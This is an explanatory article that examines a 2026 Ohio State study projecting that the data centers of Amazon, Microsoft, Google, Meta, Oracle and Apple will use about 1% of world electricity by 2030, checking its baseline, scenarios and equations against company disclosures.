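# The Ohio State study projecting that six companies' data centers will use about 1% of global electricity by 2030

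## What the study says and the terms needed to read it

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. It uses electricity to run the computers day and night and to remove the heat they give off. Data centers worldwide used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and could use 935 TWh by 2030, nearly 3% of the world's projected electricity use, according to a United Nations University report cited in the Associated Press' *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026). A terawatt-hour is one billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electricity bills.

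A few technology companies run many of the largest data centers. In 2026 a team led from Ohio State University published projections for six of them: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. The researchers estimated how much electricity the six companies' data centers will use by 2030, in which states and countries, and how that compares with local supply.

### The authors and the two versions

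Danbo Chen, the corresponding author, is a doctoral student in Ohio State's Department of Agricultural, Environmental and Development Economics. Yongyang Cai and Ani Katchova are professors in the same department. Of the other three authors, Zijun Zhou works at Meta Platforms, while Jiahong Qin and Lei Chen are at a Chinese university, Zhejiang A&F.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues' *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) first appeared as a preprint, a manuscript that researchers make public before a journal publishes it. The manuscript is dated March 2026 and went online in April. The journal Communications Sustainability had published the finished article by 30 October, when David Beasley quoted from it in *Study* (2026), a news story in the Ohio paper The Times Leader. The university's own account followed on 9 November, written by Tracy Turner, a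 communications specialist at the department's college.

One of the six authors, Zhou, works for Meta, one of the six companies in the study. The preprint lists Zhou's employer and a Meta email address on its first page, but it has no statement about competing interests or funding. The connection probably doesn't matter for the raw data. Chen and colleagues list their sources as company filings and sustainability reports, government statistics, satellite images, maps and S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database of company facilities. None of these is an internal Meta record, so the figures for Meta seem to rest on the same sort of evidence as the figures for Amazon. But the results also depend heavily on growth rates and AI shares that the authors chose themselves, which gives readers good reason to want the connection clearly disclosed.

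### The main results

The six companies' data centers used about 118 TWh in 2024, a starting figure that the authors compiled from company disclosures and utility data. They project that the total will reach 239 to 295 TWh by 2030, which is 2 to 2.5 times as much and about 1% of projected world electricity demand. The low end comes from a scenario they call "conservative" and the high end from one they call "optimistic," meaning that data centers grow fast. They use a neutral scenario between the two when they give figures for individual places.

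Nearly two-thirds of the load falls in fewer than ten states and countries. Turner reports that in the middle scenario, the data centers use more than 15 TWh a year in each of Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Ohio and Ireland. Using federal statistics, Turner finds that 15 TWh is roughly a tenth of the electricity that all Ohio customers bought in 2024. An average Ohio home uses 9,000 to 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so 15 TWh would supply 1.25 to 1.7 million homes.

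The researchers used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to search company reports, policy papers and news stories for signs of where new sites will go. They then divided each region's projected data center demand by its electricity supply to get an Electricity Demand Pressure Index. Oregon, Iowa and Ireland score high on the index, Ohio scores in the upper middle, and Texas, which has a much larger power system, scores low.

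### Power and energy

News reports about data centers give figures for both power and energy. Power, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. Energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total amount it uses over a period. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

Terawatt-hours per year can also be converted back to gigawatts. The 15 TWh for Ohio is equivalent to a steady draw of about 1.7 GW. The worldwide total of 118 TWh in 2024 is equivalent to 13.5 GW, and the range for 2030 is equivalent to 27 to 34 GW.

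Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, near Columbus, needs more than 1 GW, according to WYSO's *Columbus will become second-largest data center hub in the Great Lakes region* (2026). If it drew exactly 1 GW all year, it would account for more than half of the 15 TWh.

It almost certainly won't draw that much all year, though. Many quick calculations go wrong here because the gigawatts in an announcement usually describe the most a site can draw. A Harvard-led study of large American data centers, covered in Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026), allows a rough check. The researchers counted 56 such sites in Oregon and used an average capacity of 40 megawatts (0.04 GW) per site. At full power all year, 56 sites of that size would use 19.6 TWh. The researchers estimated that Oregon's sites use 11.1 TWh, or 57% of that.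 The 40 megawatts is an average for the whole study and may not fit Oregon exactly, but multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 still gives a ceiling on annual use in TWh.

### Hyperscale sites, PUE, generation and sales

The Harvard and Ohio State studies both cover hyperscale data centers, which are very large facilities for cloud computing, online services or AI. Usually one big technology company runs the site or is its main user. These sites vary widely in size. The Harvard team had in mind a site with several server-filled buildings of roughly 2,000 square meters each and the 40 megawatts just mentioned, while Prometheus needs at least 25 times as much power.

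Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole facility uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, a site whose computers use 10 TWh uses 12 TWh in total, and the other 2 TWh go to cooling and to losses in the wiring and power supplies. Chen and colleagues estimate the computing load of a new site and multiply it by a PUE for that site, so their figures cover whole facilities. A figure for chips or servers alone needs the same adjustment before it can be compared with theirs.

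A percentage of a state's electricity can likewise be misread, because it may be a share of generation or of retail sales. Generation is what power plants in the state produce, and retail sales are what final customers in the state buy. The two differ because states import and export electricity and because power lines lose some of it. Suppose a state generates 100 TWh and exports much of it, while its own customers buy 60 TWh. Data centers that use 12 TWh there account for 12% of generation or 20% of retail sales.

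Some published figures give data centers' electricity use as a share of generation, and others as a share of retail sales. EPRI, an American non-profit energy research institute, uses generation for the national share in *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026). Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* puts the Harvard study's Oregon sites at 18.6% of the state's retail sales. In the Ohio State work, Turner's "one-tenth" for Ohio is a share of retail sales, but the supply figure behind the index comes, at least in the preprint, from generation data, so the "one-tenth" is not Ohio's score on the index.

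### Scenarios and forecasts

Chen and colleagues often call their work a forecast in the preprint, beginning with the abstract. Turner's later account describes the estimates as "scenarios rather than precise forecasts," which fits the method better.

The study's projections are scenarios, which show what follows if certain assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. The study assumes that electricity use grows 10% a year at sites that existed in 2024, and that the AI load of newer sites grows 15%, 25% or 35% a year. It doesn't estimate how likely any of those three rates is. The range from 239 to 295 TWh is therefore not a margin of error, and the method doesn't show that 200 or 320 TWh is improbable.

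EPRI's work is a useful comparison because its assumptions are easy to picture. The low scenario assumes that most of the data centers now under construction in the United States are running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario assumes that all of the data centers under construction or in advanced planning are running, plus 30% of those in early planning. Data centers use 9% of US electricity generation in the low scenario and 17% in the high one.

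The top of the Ohio State study's range is only 23% above the bottom, even though the study covers six companies spread across the world. This narrower range does not imply greater certainty.

The study's range is narrow partly because existing sites grow by the same 10% in all three scenarios. Such ranges can also become outdated quickly. EPRI's new estimates of data center load are 60% higher than those it published in 2024.

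### Is it AI that uses the 1%?

The projected 239 to 295 TWh covers everything the six companies' data centers do, and Turner says the totals include both AI and non-AI work. The result is popularly shortened to "AI data centers could use 1% of the world's electricity." The preprint's wording makes this reading easy, since its title refers to "AI data centers" and its abstract to "AI-driven data centers." In CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*, Gianluca Guidi, lead author of the Harvard study, likewise says that such buildings handle emails, photos and streamed shows as well as chatbot questions.

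The study's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much of the 1% is AI. It assumes that from 2028 AI will make up 60% of data center activity at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 50% at Oracle and 35% at Apple. If AI used 60% of the six companies' data center electricity, that would be 143 to 177 TWh in 2030, or about 0.6% of world demand. The United Nations University report gives a lower share for AI, 40% of all data centers' energy by 2030, up from about 20% now. At that share, the six companies' AI would use 96 to 118 TWh, or about 0.4% of world demand.

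Both numbers could be too low, and neither is a finding of the study. Chen and colleagues note that AI equipment can draw up to six times the power of conventional racks, so 60% of the activity might use much more than 60% of the electricity. The short form also omits AI that runs in other operators' data centers, because the study counts only these six companies.

### What changed between the preprint and the article

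The totals stayed the same, as did the finding that nearly two-thirds of the load is in fewer than ten places. The quotations in The Times Leader and the university's account show that other things changed.

| | Preprint | Later version | Where the later version appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places above 15 TWh in the middle scenario | Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas, Ireland | Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Ohio, Ireland | Turner; The Times Leader quotes the same five as "dominant hubs" |
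| Name of the index | Power Stress Index | Electricity Demand Pressure Index | Turner |
| Places that stand out on the index | Oregon, Virginia and Ireland in the abstract; Oregon, Iowa and Ireland in part of the results | Oregon, Iowa, Ireland | Turner |
| Growth in demand for computing | "unprecedented" | "sharp" | The Times Leader |

For readers in Ohio, the most important change is the swap of Ohio for Texas. The preprint names Ohio as one of four North American clusters, with Virginia, Texas and North Carolina, but its text gives no figure for the state. The figure reported in local news first appeared in the later version. Neither Turner nor Beasley gives a reason for the change. The worldwide totals stayed the same, so the authors most likely revised how they divide the load among places. The revision could have been small, since a slight adjustment can reverse the order of two states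 at, for example, 14 and 16 TWh.

The authors also became more careful about causes. They wrote in the preprint that sun, wind, cool weather and tax incentives "sustain" the North American clusters, but the passage Beasley quotes from the article states only that the clusters "coincide with" existing infrastructure, large electricity markets and policy support. This weaker claim is easier to support by reading company reports and news stories. The index's new name is also milder, since using a large share of a region's electricity does not by itself put the grid under stress.

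The six companies account for 23% to 33% of the projected growth in data centers' electricity use between 2024 and 2030, not the 75% reported in Beasley's story. The study projects that the six companies' use will grow by 121 to 177 TWh over that period. Use by all data centers grows by 530 TWh, from 415 to 945, in the International Energy Agency projection that Chen and colleagues cite. The 75% probably comes from a note in the preprint, which puts the six companies' share of the world's hyperscale or cloud-linked capacity at 70 to 75%.

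## Which electricity is counted, and how much the six companies use now

Chen and colleagues count all the electricity, for AI or anything else, used by data centers that one of the six companies owns or leases long-term. The lease rule comes from a footnote in the preprint that defines a site as a distinct operating campus under a company's control at the end of 2024. The footnote describes the list of sites, and the preprint doesn't separately define what the 118 TWh baseline covers, but presumably the same boundary applies.

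The researchers chose these six companies for their large data center operations, AI investments and public information about facilities and energy use, Turner reports. The last reason doesn't fully fit Amazon, which is probably the largest electricity user of the six but doesn't publish its total electricity use.

### Hard cases at the boundary

Some AI developers train their models on rented servers. If OpenAI rents servers in a Microsoft data center, the electricity they use is part of Microsoft's share of the study's total. The same applies to developers that rent from Amazon, Google or Oracle. Each company's figure therefore includes a lot of electricity used for customers' work, not only for its own products.

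A whole campus on a long lease counts, but colocation is harder to classify. In colocation, a company rents a few halls or racks in a building that a landlord runs for several tenants. It is unclear from the footnote whether such a building is "under the company's control," or whether the landlord's cooling counts along with the tenant's servers.

The study does not cover specialist AI cloud companies such as Nebius, which broke ground in May 2026 on a 1.2 GW site in Missouri, according to New Energy World's *How hyperscalers are changing the electricity system* (2026). At full power all year, the site would use 10.5 TWh, none of which the study would count as Nebius's use. If one of the six companies rented the capacity, whether the study counted that electricity would depend on who controls the campus, which would usually be Nebius.

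xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, is a simpler case. It runs its own very large sites around Memphis, Tennessee, and they are outside the boundary however big they get. So are the data centers of Chinese operators such as Alibaba and Tencent. Columbia Business School puts data center use in 2024 at 180 TWh in the United States, 100 TWh in China and 70 TWh in Europe. China's data centers alone therefore used almost as much as the study's whole baseline, and most of that electricity presumably went to Chinese companies.

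The baseline is about 28% of the 415 TWh that the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates all data centers used in 2024. "AI data centers" is an imprecise name for this group, which includes a building where Apple stores phone backups but excludes an xAI campus built only for AI.

### Where the AI shares come from

The preprint's AI share for each company, the fraction of its data center activity that goes to AI, rises in two steps.

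| Company | 2025 | 2026–2027 | 2028–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Microsoft | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Google | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Apple | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft committed large sums to AI early and installed AI chips in bulk, that Oracle turned to AI services later, and that Apple tries to run much of its AI on customers' own devices. These are decent reasons to rank Apple below Meta, but they don't explain why Meta starts at 0.35 rather than 0.25 or 0.45, and the preprint cites no measurement for any of the values. It also seems unlikely that four such different businesses would all reach exactly 0.60 in the same year.

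Separate numbers for AI would be hard to get. A Harvard-led team that studied large American data centers could not tell how much electricity each one used for AI and how much for other computing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*. Microsoft and Google don't separate the two in the electricity figures they publish either.

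Industry-wide estimates offer a loose check on the study's starting values. The United Nations University report covered by the Associated Press attributes about 20% of data centers' energy to AI today, and EPRI's range is 15% to 25%, according to Energy Central. The study's 2025 shares are higher, at 25% to 35%, as expected, because the industry averages include the server rooms of banks and hospitals, which do little AI work.

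The amounts are plausible too. If AI used a third of the six companies' 118 TWh baseline and 20% of the 448 TWh that all data centers used in 2025, it used about 39 TWh at the six companies and 90 TWh worldwide. The six would then account for a bit under half of the world's AI electricity, which seems low, if anything, given how much of the hardware they own. So the 2025 shares are reasonable guesses, but the jump to 0.60 in 2028 has much less support.

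The AI shares also affect the projection for new sites. The authors project the AI load and divide it by the AI share to get the total, so a higher share produces a lower total for the same AI load.

### What Google and Microsoft disclose

The preprint's text doesn't break down the 118 TWh by company, so checking it means adding up the companies' own reports, which are less comparable than they look.

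Google's reporting is the most useful because it separates data centers from everything else. Its data centers used 30.8 TWh in 2024 and more than 42 TWh in 2025. Their use rose 38.4% in 2025, to more than double the 2022 level, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

Two other figures for Google are slightly larger. The whole company, including its offices, used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025. Its total energy use, including natural gas and fuel for vehicles and backup generators, was 44.0 TWh. The 44.0 TWh figure comes from the *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, a letter in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviews selected environmental figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

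Growth rates for Google as a whole and for its data centers get mixed up in the same way. The company's electricity use grew 37% in 2025. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, calls this the largest load growth in the company's history. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), growth was 27% the year before, and the 2025 level was roughly 3.5 times that of 2019. The headline of New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* pairs the company's total with a 39% increase, which is the rate for the data centers. The error makes little difference for Google because data centers use over 97% of its electricity.

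Google's treatment of leased data centers matters more. According to the accountants' letter, Alphabet's purchased electricity covers its owned data centers but, at leased ones, only its own computing equipment. Alphabet reports emissions from the landlord's cooling and other overhead at colocation sites in a different category, which came to 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. At the average carbon intensity of the grids Google uses, that corresponds to about 1.6 TWh. The real amount would be larger if Alphabet subtracted purchases of renewable power before calculating those emissions. Either way, Google's figure is somewhat too small for a study that counts whole facilities.

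Microsoft publishes a total for all its offices, laboratories and data centers, both owned and leased, but does not give the data centers' share. According to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the company used 37.0 TWh of electricity in fiscal 2025, up 24% from 29.8 TWh in fiscal 2024. It used 10.8 TWh in fiscal 2020.

The same document lists electricity use by location, but only for data centers that Microsoft owns. The 29 locations used 15.9 TWh in fiscal 2025, or 43% of the company's total. The list leaves out some very small sites and the electricity used to test new ones, but these can't account for the other 21 TWh. If Microsoft's offices and laboratories use about as small a share of its electricity as Google's non-data-center operations do, then leased data centers used roughly 20 TWh, more than the data centers Microsoft owns.

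A baseline that counts only the sites Microsoft owns would be 20 TWh lower than one that also counts every building it rents. That difference is larger than Meta's total electricity use in 2024.

### Meta, Apple and Oracle

Meta reported 18.4 TWh for 2024. Its data centers mostly run its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram, so renting and reselling complicate its figure less than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

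Apple and Oracle are much smaller. Chen and colleagues' table of rough market shares gives Oracle 3% to 4% and Apple less than 2%. These shares mix cloud revenue with data center capacity, so they can't be converted into terawatt-hours. A sum that leaves out both companies will be a few terawatt-hours too low, so if it still exceeds 118 TWh, adding them would only widen the gap.

### No common rule for reporting

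These companies have no shared standard for reporting how much electricity their data centers use. Microsoft and Alphabet both follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for emissions, and both use "operational control" to decide which facilities to count. Yet one publishes a single total for its data centers and the other a list of owned sites. Microsoft's reporting year ends in June and Alphabet's in December, so Microsoft's 2025 figures cover a period that starts six months earlier.

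Outside accountants reviewed the total electricity or energy figure at both companies, but only to provide limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full audit. Deloitte, Microsoft's reviewer, did not cover the list of individual data centers. Ernst & Young warns that acceptable measurement methods can give materially different results.

Fengqi You, an energy engineering professor at Cornell University, said in Borenstein's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers rival most countries*, "We cannot manage what companies do not disclose." Amazon is the clearest example of this lack of disclosure.

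### Estimating Amazon's electricity from its water

Amazon does not publish its total electricity use, but it does publish two water figures that together allow an estimate. Its data centers used 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, and they use 0.12 liters for every kilowatt-hour that goes to the computing equipment.

The 2.5 billion gallons equal 9.46 billion liters. Dividing by 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives 78.9 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 79 TWh of computing load in 2025. Amazon has not published this total, which is calculated from disclosed figures.

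Rounding alone makes the electricity estimate a bit uncertain. A reported 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125, which gives a range of 76 to 82 TWh. The gallons are also rounded, and allowing for both widens the range to about 74 to 84 TWh.

The bigger worry is that the two water figures may not cover the same buildings or count water in the same way, which would make the division invalid. If the gallons came from a wider set of sites than the ratio did, the result would be too high.

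Two other problems lower the estimate. Amazon's figures exclude colocation sites that other companies run, so the estimate omits the electricity Amazon uses there. The estimate also covers only computing equipment, while the study counts whole facilities. Google's data centers have a PUE of 1.09, well below the industry average of 1.54 that Brandt cites. Even at Google's PUE, 79 TWh of computing would mean 86 TWh for the facilities.

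A rougher version of the calculation gives a computing load of about 64 TWh for 2024, the baseline year, or 70 TWh in total at a PUE of 1.09. The implied growth from 2024 to 2025 is 23%, close to Microsoft's 24% and well below Google's 38%, so the estimates for the two years are at least plausible together.

### Is 118 TWh too low?

For Microsoft, the average of fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 is a reasonable estimate for calendar 2024, since each fiscal year covers half of it. The resulting sum is below.

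| Company | Electricity in 2024 (TWh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 30.8 | Data centers |
| Microsoft | 33.4 | Whole company, averaged from two fiscal years |
| Meta | 18.4 | Electricity use as reported by the company |
| Amazon | about 64 | Computing load inferred from water figures |
| Total | about 147 | Leaves out Apple and Oracle |

The total is about a quarter higher than the study's baseline. Adding overhead for Amazon brings it to 152 TWh, and Apple and Oracle would add a little more. The total should also exclude Microsoft's offices, but they would account for only about 1 TWh if they use the same share of the company's electricity as Google's offices do.

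Almost half of this sum depends on the water calculation, but the baseline can be checked without it. Google, Microsoft and Meta together used about 83 TWh. If the baseline is right, only 35 TWh remains for Amazon, Oracle and Apple combined. Amazon would then have used at most about as much as Microsoft. But according to the preprint, Amazon's cloud business is the largest operator in the world, with 30% to 31% of the cloud market against about 20% for Microsoft. Market share is a poor guide to electricity use, since Google has only 13% of the cloud market but uses nearly as much power as Microsoft because of search and YouTube. Still, 35 TWh looks low for all three companies.

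There is some evidence on the other side. The authors check their 2030 projection by multiplying the IEA's world total for data center electricity by 70%, the share used by hyperscale data centers, and then by 40%, the six companies' share of hyperscale activity. Applying the same shares to the IEA's 415 TWh for 2024 gives 116 TWh, almost exactly the baseline.

That match is less reassuring than it looks. The preprint's note that gives the six companies 70% to 75% of hyperscale capacity also gives hyperscale operators about 41% of the world's data center capacity, which is nearly the reverse of the shares used in the check. The check probably swaps the two numbers, though this barely changes their product. But the note's shares describe capacity, and the largest operators probably run their equipment harder than a typical company does, so their share of electricity should be higher than their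 share of capacity.

The Harvard-led estimate is a more serious reason for doubt. It puts electricity use at 403 large American sites, regardless of operator, at 82 TWh for the year to April 2025, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. Microsoft used about 20 TWh in North America over roughly the same period, some of it in leased space that the count may not include, and Google probably used more. The total is therefore hard to reconcile with Amazon using 64 TWh worldwide, if most of that was in the United States. But the count covers only sites the researchers could assess, and lead author Gianluca Guidi told CBS News that the estimate is probably too low.

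The gap could also exist because the study's facility data missed many of the buildings that Microsoft and Amazon rent. The baseline would then be too low, even though the footnote says that long-term leases count. The authors could settle this by publishing the 118 TWh broken down by company.

The baseline is probably too low. It would be right only if Amazon used about half the electricity that its water figures imply, or if the study leaves out much of the companies' leased capacity. How far off it is depends almost entirely on Amazon. If Amazon's facilities used 45 TWh in 2024, the six companies' total would be about 128 TWh, and if they used 70 TWh, it would be about 152 TWh.

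An error in the baseline also grows, because the study applies 10% annual growth to electricity use at existing sites. Every 10 TWh missing in 2024 becomes almost 18 TWh by 2030. If the true starting point was 150 TWh, the 2030 projections would be about 57 TWh too low on the study's own assumptions, a shortfall as large as the gap between its conservative and optimistic scenarios.

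## How the study gets from 2024 to 2030

Chen and colleagues separately project the electricity used by sites that operated in 2024 and by sites that the companies add from 2025 on. Four premises summarize the preprint's equations.

1. Existing-site load starts at 118 TWh in 2024 and grows 10% a year in every scenario.
2. The AI part of new-site load grows 15% a year in the conservative scenario, 25% in the neutral one and 35% in the optimistic one.
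3. A company's whole new-site load in a given year is the AI part divided by the company's AI share for that year.
4. A company's total is its existing-site load plus its new-site load.

The researchers apply these rules to each company and add up the results. They also simulate different sets of building locations for each scenario and take the average.

The preprint gives no source for the 10% or for the three AI growth rates. The closest it comes is an unsourced remark that the capacity of large operators typically grows 10% to 20% a year.

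### Existing sites account for most of the 2030 total

At 10% growth a year, the starting load of 118 TWh grows by a factor of about 1.77 over six years, reaching 209 TWh in 2030 without any new sites. The published totals are 239 TWh in the conservative scenario and 295 TWh in the optimistic one, so new sites add only about 30 TWh in the first and 86 TWh in the second.

Existing sites also account for most of the growth, even though the study is mainly about where companies will build new AI data centers. Electricity use at the existing sites rises by 91 TWh, which is 75% of the total increase in the conservative scenario and 51% in the optimistic one.

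Growth of 10% a year means that a site already running in 2024 would use 77% more electricity by 2030. That is more plausible for a whole campus, which is what the study counts as a site, than for a single building with a fixed grid connection, because a company can put up more buildings on a campus. It can also replace the equipment inside them. Chips and servers last five to six years and the buildings more than 30, according to an Amazon summary of its chief executive's 2026 letter to shareholders. By 2030 most of the computers running in 2024 will be gone, and the AI equipment that replaces some of them needs far more power per rack.

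Meta is already refitting older computing sites for AI, according to the preprint. In the projection, electricity use at those refitted sites grows 10% a year in all three scenarios, because the 15%, 25% and 35% rates apply only to new sites.

### The effect of dividing by a rising AI share

The study estimates a company's total load by dividing its AI load by AI's share of the company's activity. If that share is 30%, then 10 TWh of AI load should come with about 23 TWh of other load, for a total of 33 TWh. The problem is that the study raises the AI share over time and applies each year's share to every site added since 2025, including those already running.

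The table below shows this calculation for Amazon, whose AI share rises from 0.30 in 2025 to 0.40 in 2026 and 0.60 in 2028. The starting AI load of 10 TWh is made up for the example, and changing it would scale every number by the same factor.

| Amazon's new-site load (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI part grows 15% a year | 33.3 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 33.5 |
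| AI part grows 25% a year | 33.3 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 50.9 |
| AI part grows 35% a year | 33.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 | 41.0 | 55.4 | 74.7 |

In the conservative scenario, electricity use for AI doubles in five years (1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01). AI's share of the total also doubles, so total use in 2030 is almost the same as in 2025, even if a company such as Amazon opens new sites throughout that period. In the optimistic scenario, electricity use for AI grows to 4.48 times its 2025 level and total use to 2.24 times.

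Between those years, the total for new sites drops or stalls whenever the AI share steps up. In 2028 it falls by 23% in the conservative scenario and by 10% in the optimistic one. The drop comes entirely from changing the divisor from 0.40 to 0.60, as nothing happens in 2028 that would make Amazon switch off a tenth of its new computers. Growth of 10% at existing sites probably hides the drop in the company totals.

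The same arithmetic gives Apple the fastest growth at new sites. Its AI share rises only from 0.25 to 0.35, so its new-site load grows 1.4 times in the conservative scenario and 3.2 times in the optimistic one. Yet the researchers chose a low AI share for Apple because they expect it to build less AI infrastructure than the others. The formula can therefore produce the opposite of what they expect for a company, though Apple is small enough that this hardly affects the total.

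The study also implicitly assumes that each company's new sites have the same mix of AI and other work as the company as a whole. New campuses probably devote a larger share of their load to AI. If that share were 90% in 2030 instead of about 60%, new sites would use 20 to 57 TWh for the same AI load, and the six companies' total would be 229 to 266 TWh.

### The formula for a single site

A second calculation in the preprint estimates the electricity use of one site from its equipment. The authors multiply the number of accelerators (the specialized chips that do most AI computing) by their average power draw, the fraction of time they are busy and their operating hours. They do this separately for chips that train AI models and chips that run finished models (inference), then add the two results and multiply by the site's PUE.

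Suppose a site has 100,000 training chips that draw 1 kilowatt each and are busy 80% of the year. They use 0.70 TWh. Its 50,000 inference chips draw 0.7 kilowatts each and are busy 30% of the time, which adds 0.09 TWh. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site uses 0.95 TWh a year.

The equation is fine, with two reservations. It treats chips waiting for work as drawing no power, but they still draw some. The preprint also already reduces the operating hours for time out of use, so multiplying by the busy fraction may subtract some idle time twice. Both problems would make the result too low.

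The inputs are a bigger concern. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to extract chip counts, power draw and other inputs from retrieved documents. They then asked it to project those numbers forward, with capacity growing 10% to 20% and efficiency improving 1% to 3% a year. Companies rarely publish chip counts for individual sites, so many of the inputs are probably the model's guesses.

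This may not matter much for the 239 to 295 TWh, because the equations for the yearly totals use the fixed growth rates and AI shares, not chip counts or PUE. The site-level results help divide each company's load among places. They may also supply the AI load at new sites in 2025, to which the authors apply the 15%, 25% or 35% growth. But the preprint neither gives that starting value nor explains where it comes from, so nobody can rerun the projection exactly.

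### Reconstructing the missing 2025 figure

One clue about 2025 is a projection in the preprint's results section that the companies' combined use will rise by about 40% to 70% "over the period." The period is most likely 2025 to 2030, because the sentence describes a chart of the individual companies whose caption gives that range. It can't be 2024 to 2030, because the total at least doubles between those years.

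The preprint has no table of yearly totals, so the 2025 level has to be worked out from published numbers. If 239 TWh is 40% more than the 2025 level, that level was 171 TWh. If 295 TWh is 70% more, it was 174 TWh. These results are close, so both increases are probably relative to 2025.

The projection implies that the six companies' electricity use would jump by about 45% in a single year, from 118 TWh to a little over 170, and then grow by only 7% a year in the conservative scenario or 11% in the optimistic one. None of the companies is known to have increased its use by 45% in 2025. Google's data centers came closest, at 38%.

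The reconstruction doesn't fully agree with the equations. Existing sites would use 130 TWh in 2025, leaving about 41 TWh for new sites in the conservative scenario. New-site use would then have to fall to 30 TWh by 2030, but in the equations it stays level or grows at every company over those five years. Working backward from the equations instead gives a 2025 total of roughly 155 to 168 TWh and growth of about 50% to 80% by 2030. The preprint's use of "approximately" may explain some of the difference.

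The equations as printed also don't reproduce the published range, and rounding can't explain the difference. If all three scenarios start from the same AI load in 2025, five years of growth at 35% a year instead of 15% should make the optimistic new-site load 2.23 times the conservative one, whatever the AI shares are. The published totals give a ratio of 2.87 (86 divided by 30). The scenarios may start from different levels, or they may differ in something that isn't in the equations.

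In the study's description of its charts, the optimistic scenario speeds up notably after 2027. This only partly matches the study's equations, which show new-site load in that scenario falling in 2028 at Amazon and Google, barely rising at Microsoft, and speeding up only from 2029.

A 2025 level around 170 TWh is not far from what the companies' own figures suggest. Amazon's average PUE is 1.14, according to Trellis' *AI threatens Big Tech's clean energy agenda*, so the 79 TWh of computing load inferred from Amazon's water use becomes about 90 TWh for whole facilities. Adding Google's and Microsoft's electricity for 2025 and Meta's for 2024 gives at least 187 TWh. The first-year jump therefore makes up for much of the low baseline, and the slow growth afterward is the more doubtful part of the projection.

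### Rerunning the projection with other growth rates

The table below changes one growth rate at a time and keeps everything else as published. When the rate for existing sites changes, the load added for new sites stays at 30 to 86 TWh. The slower AI growth case starts from the conservative result, and the faster case starts from the optimistic result.

| Change | Six companies in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
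| None (published range) | 239–295 |
| Existing sites grow 5% a year | 188–244 |
| Existing sites grow 15% a year | 303–359 |
| AI load at new sites grows 5% a year | 228 |
| AI load at new sites grows 50% a year | 355 |

Changing the existing-site rate by five percentage points shifts the result by 51 to 64 TWh, about as much as the gap between the conservative and optimistic scenarios, but the study never varies this rate. Cutting AI growth at new sites from 15% to 5% lowers the total by only 11 TWh.

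A cruder test applies a single growth rate to the companies' total electricity use, without separating old sites from new ones. Microsoft's use grew 24% in fiscal 2025, a moderate rate well below Google's. US grid power supplied to data centers of all operators rose by a similar 25% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The next table applies the 24% rate for different lengths of time, starting from the study's baseline and from the 150 TWh that company disclosures suggest.

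| Growth of the six companies' total | From 118 TWh | From 150 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 24% a year through 2030 | 429 | 545 |
| 24% through 2027, then 10% | 299 | 381 |
| 24% through 2026, then 5% | 221 | 280 |
| 24% through 2026, then none | 181 | 231 |

Even from the lower baseline, three years of growth at Microsoft's recent rate followed by three years at 10% would put electricity use slightly above the study's optimistic scenario in 2030. Electricity use would fall below the conservative scenario only if growth slowed sharply and soon. If growth stayed at 24% a year through 2027, it would then have to drop to less than 2% a year to meet that condition.

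### The case for faster growth

The companies' plans for 2026 and 2027 make a sharp slowdown before 2028 look unlikely. Amazon says its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. The previous doubling took about three years, from 2022 to 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. Doubling in two years would raise capacity growth from about 26% a year to about 40%.

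Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had added another gigawatt of capacity in the latest quarter and was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. If it keeps adding a gigawatt each quarter and Amazon repeats its 2025 pace, the two companies will together add 7.9 GW a year. If each year's additions draw 57% of full power on average, as the Harvard-led estimate implies for Oregon's large sites, they would use 39 TWh a year. The study projects that electricity use by all six companies will grow by only 20 to 30 TWh a year on average.

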